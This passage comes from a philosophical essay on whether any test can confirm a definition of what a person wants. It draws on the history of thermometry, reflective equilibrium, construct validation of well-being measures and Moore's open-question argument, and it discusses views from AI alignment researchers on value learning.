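The totals are again 50, 30 and 20, but A ranks the phone first in one half and behind friends in the other. The gap between phone and friends shifts by 1.69, more than three times the shift's standard error of 0.50. If A's defender had said that the phone's position was irrelevant to what Ana wants, A has failed as mercury did, and the investigator has shown this without having to say what Ana wants.

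The defender can still reply that the two halves are different situations, in which Ana wants different things. That reply would not work for Regnault's mercury thermometers, because he could put both in the same bath, and a thermometer hardly warms the bath it measures. Ana cannot live the same evening twice, and the way someone offers her a choice may change what she wants. The investigator therefore has to decide whether the phone's position changes what Ana wants or only distorts the measurement of it, and that decision is a normative assumption.

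The principle of single value is also less secure for wants. If two applications of a definition give different results for Tom, the definition may be faulty, or Tom may have no single ranking of the job abroad and his father. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that researchers can certify a quantity as measurable on a given scale before they theorise about it. On that view, a tester could learn something about wanting from repeated disagreement between results, without a theory of what wants are.

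A worse problem arises if several definitions pass. Regnault was lucky that air passed his test and mercury failed it. Suppose A's defender narrows it to evenings when Ana has the phone beside her, and A then gives the same results in March as in May, while B gives the same results whether Ana writes her plans down or says them aloud. Both would pass Regnault's test but still put the phone at opposite ends of Ana's ranking. According to the NYU notes, removing extra assumptions makes a verdict more trustworthy but cannot guarantee that there will be one.

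His test would also pass a dial with the needle painted on at 20 degrees, because it always agrees with other dials painted the same way. The dial fails because its needle does not move between ice and steam. The rule that everyone wants to work every evening is like the painted dial. To reject it, a tester needs cases like ice and steam, in which what people want is known to differ.

Even the fixed points took work to establish. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 degrees before it boiled explosively. Later scientists used steam at standard pressure instead of boiling water because its temperature was steadier, and they did not need to know what that temperature really was. Granados Mateo quotes Chang's comment that if good fixed points "do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured."

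The investigator can look for fixed points among Ana's wants in the same way, by keeping the comparisons on which her choices, plans and words agree at every hour and under every wording. For example, she prefers a hot meal to food poisoning, and keeping her hand out of a flame to holding it there. These comparisons rule out the painted dial. They also rule out the reversed account of Ana, if the investigator assumes that a person wants what she always says, plans and does. Defenders of A and B share this assumption.

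The fixed points don't settle the case of the phone, because Ana's choices, plans and words conflict there. A and B agree at the fixed points but differ on the phone, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees but differ by six degrees in the middle of the scale. The investigator therefore needs something besides the fixed points to choose between A and B.

### Adjusting the definition and the verdicts together

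One proposal is to test the definition by reflective equilibrium, the method the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls used to bring general principles and judgements about particular cases into agreement. The investigator compares a utility definition with verdicts such as "Leo wants to stop smoking" and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit. This circularity is not in itself an objection, because the method never claims that any verdict is certain at the start.

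Chang describes the history of thermometers in similar terms and calls the process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a system they suspect is imperfect, use it to find its own faults, and correct it, as they did when they came to trust thermometers over touch. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, in notes on the later chapters, compares this to Newton's method for solving equations, which starts with a guess and uses a formula to improve it.

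The comparison also shows the weakness of the method, which is that the result can depend on the starting point. To find a number whose square is 2, one can repeatedly replace a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414, which approach the square root of 2. Starting from −1, it gives the same numbers with a minus sign, which approach the negative root, an equally good solution. Similarly, an investigator who starts from the judgement that people want what they plan could revise his way to a consistent position around B, while one who starts from choices in the moment could arrive at A. Neither would have any conflicts left, so neither would have a reason within his own position to change it.

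Agreement among weak standards can still be evidence that they are right. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics used other methods, such as timing how long hot objects took to cool. According to NYU, each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Such agreement helps only if the standards don't share a source of error, and the same condition applies to counting Ana's sister as evidence.

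Kosoy plans to use a version of this approach to settle doubts about her own theory. She starts with the simplest model, in which a person is a single agent with one utility function, and would complicate it only when it fails. She would then check whether the theory meets intuitive requirements, compare it with cognitive science, and apply it to the edge cases that confuse philosophers. If it holds up, she expects the theory to become a source of intuitions, as the thermometer did for heat.

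Her comparison with cognitive science is the most valuable part of the plan, because the findings don't depend on anybody's opinion about wanting. A theory that predicted, for example, which habits people drop once they notice them would deserve some trust, but it would still be a theory of how people work. Suppose it describes Ana as an agent with a simple goal of resting and a separate planning process that overrules the goal a day ahead. A's defender would call the resting goal what she wants, while B's defender would call it what she has to overcome. The theory could be right about the mechanism and still not show which defender is right.

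### Whether there is anything to find

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a person has no single correct utility function for an investigator to find. In his view, collections of atoms do not come with utility functions attached. We assign preferences to people because it is a convenient way to model them, and there are several ways to do so. He advises AI designers to aim for a trustworthy process for learning about people.

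Kosoy's comparison with the sun's centre of mass partly answers this, because every reasonable way of drawing the sun's boundary gives nearly the same centre. If every reasonable model of Ana likewise gave nearly the same ranking, the lack of a uniquely correct one would hardly matter. But A and B are both reasonable models of her, and they disagree about half of her evenings. So Steiner's argument is strong mainly where reasonable models disagree. His alternative is also circular, since somebody has to say what makes a process trustworthy. But it may make the judgement easier, because Ana can see whether a process asks her before acting and lets her correct it.

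Others hope to find the fact in the brain, where some neuroscientists and economists hold that particular areas literally compute utility. *The Futile Search for True Utility* (Fumagalli 2013) gives reasons to doubt that economists should build their theory on this idea. In this debate "utility" can mean a representation of choices, an experienced pleasure or a quantity in the brain, and adding the third meaning does not show that it is the real one. An investigator who scanned Ana would arrive at A again if he picked the signal that best predicts her choices, and would be measuring liking if he picked the one that rises when she says she is enjoying herself.

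Economists who accept that people make mistakes often try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) objected that this treats each human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a cafeteria customer picks cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. We cannot learn which he prefers by removing his errors of reasoning, because he has made none. He responds to how the food is arranged, and he may have no underlying preference between the two.

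Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in any such inner agent. He seems right about cases like Mira's mushroom, since we don't need a theory of her hidden self to know that she would leave it alone if she knew what it was. But Ana has no false belief to correct. To call her evenings on the phone a mistake, B's defender has to say what makes them one. The natural answer is that they depart from what she really wants, which assumes the inner agent again.

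Perhaps some of a person's wants form a ranking and others do not. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have values that they cannot weigh on one scale. The researchers therefore think that learning a reward from people suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Ana may rank three bus routes to work but have no ranking between an evening with friends and an evening of rest. A definition could then be right about the bus routes, but any definition that ranked the evenings would be wrong about them.

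### Theory before correlations

Cronbach and Meehl designed construct validation for cases like this, where there is no direct standard to check a measure against. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, examine how researchers apply it to questionnaires about well-being. They approve of the method in principle and compare it with Chang's account of temperature. A measure is valid to the extent that a plausible theory inspired it, people's answers show that it tracks something, and its results fit what else we know. They argue that in practice researchers neglect the theory and rely on correlations.

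Correlations alone do not rule out enough measures, because nearly everything related to well-being correlates with nearly everything else. Two measures can both show plausible correlations while disagreeing about what matters most. For example, people's evaluations of their lives as a whole follow material prosperity more closely, while their reports of their feelings more closely follow such things as whether others treated them with respect and whether they had friends to count on. Some researchers preferred the life evaluations because they respond more to income and good government. But that is a reason to prefer them only if well-being depends on those things, which is part of what researchers needed the measure to find out.

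The other example is a popular questionnaire of twenty mood words. Its designers began with a long list of English words and used statistics to find the few needed to reproduce the longer list's results. The questionnaire includes "attentive" and "alert" but omits joy, sadness, anxiety and peace of mind. It passes the standard tests, yet hardly anyone would choose its twenty words to describe a happy life.

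Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further requirement, normative validity, which says that a measure must respect what is important about the thing it measures. Ana's investigator would therefore have to state why anyone should care about the function before he collects correlations. If a helper will act on the function, choices that Ana regrets every morning may be a poor basis for it, however well they predict her choices the next evening.

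Theory may be a poor guide too. Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* quotes Alexandrova saying that the main philosophical theories of well-being are too abstract to use in practice. For example, the theory that Ana wants what a fully informed Ana would want her to want gives no method for scoring a particular Tuesday. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) argues that construct validation can answer sceptics only if theories of well-being are open to revision by data. Somebody who thinks that philosophers establish what well-being is without empirical evidence will not accept a correlation as a reason to change the theory. Likewise, if a tester has decided by argument that Ana wants what she endorses, he will not count how she spends her evenings as evidence against his definition.

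### Is, ought and the open question

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good" cannot be defined in terms of ordinary facts. A person can agree that a thing is pleasant, for example, and still sensibly ask whether it is good, and the same is true of any other such fact. Similarly, the investigator can know that Ana plans evenings with friends, enjoys them and approves of them, and still ask whether they are what she wants.

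A definition can be correct even if the question of whether it is correct stays open. People who knew what water was could sensibly ask whether it was H₂O, and it was. Moore's test shows at most that "Ana wants what she plans" is not true by the meaning of the words. Chemists could answer the question about water by finding what explains how water behaves, but an explanation of how Ana behaves would include both the pull of the phone and her plans, and would not settle which of them counts as what she wants. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi 2021) discusses a prominent account on which a measure is valid if the attribute causes what people observe. A and B could both meet that condition if "want" may refer either to whatever leads Ana to pick up the phone or to her reasons for planning otherwise.

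Whether any test avoids assuming the answer depends on how normative the word "want" is. If a tester means only "is disposed to choose in the moment", the question about Ana is factual, and A answers it. If he means "has reason to pursue by her own lights", the answer depends partly on a normative standard. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls generalisations of this second kind "mixed claims", because their terms are defined using such a standard. She argues that scientists should keep these claims and develop principles for using them legitimately. Here, that would mean the tester publishes his standard with his result, so that Ana can dispute it.

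Kosoy disputes the conclusion that people have no real values for a definition to capture. She says that whenever we ask whether an AI is good, safe or aligned, we use words that make sense only if we have more or less well-defined values, and whenever we ask which design to choose, we treat ourselves as agents who choose according to those values. This is a good answer to a critic who says that nobody has a utility function and then recommends one design as better. It does not show that the assumption is true, since people can need an assumption that is false. A critic could also accept that people have values but deny that those values form a single function. The argument also does not help us choose between A and B, because defenders of both already agree that Ana wants something.

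### Ruling out without confirming

These arguments are a bigger problem for confirming a definition than for rejecting one. An investigator can reject a definition that gives inconsistent results, as A did when he moved the phone. For this he needs only the defender's agreement that the phone's position was irrelevant. He can reject the painted dial and the reversed Ana using a few undisputed comparisons. He cannot confirm B this way, because a rival definition that matches B on every undisputed comparison passes whenever B does.

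Rejecting a definition also depends on other assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never counts against a single hypothesis, only against a group of them. When B failed to predict choices made in the moment, its defender kept the utilities and changed the choice model. Tests like Regnault's leave less room for this because they involve few other assumptions.

Suppose an investigator has ten candidate definitions and gives each a 5% chance of being right, which leaves a 50% chance that none of them is. Suppose also that a correct definition would certainly pass his tests, and that the tests eliminate six candidates. The remaining four now have about a 7% chance each, so each of them is still probably wrong, and the chance that none is right has risen to about 71%. More tests of the same kind would keep raising that chance unless he also thinks of better definitions.
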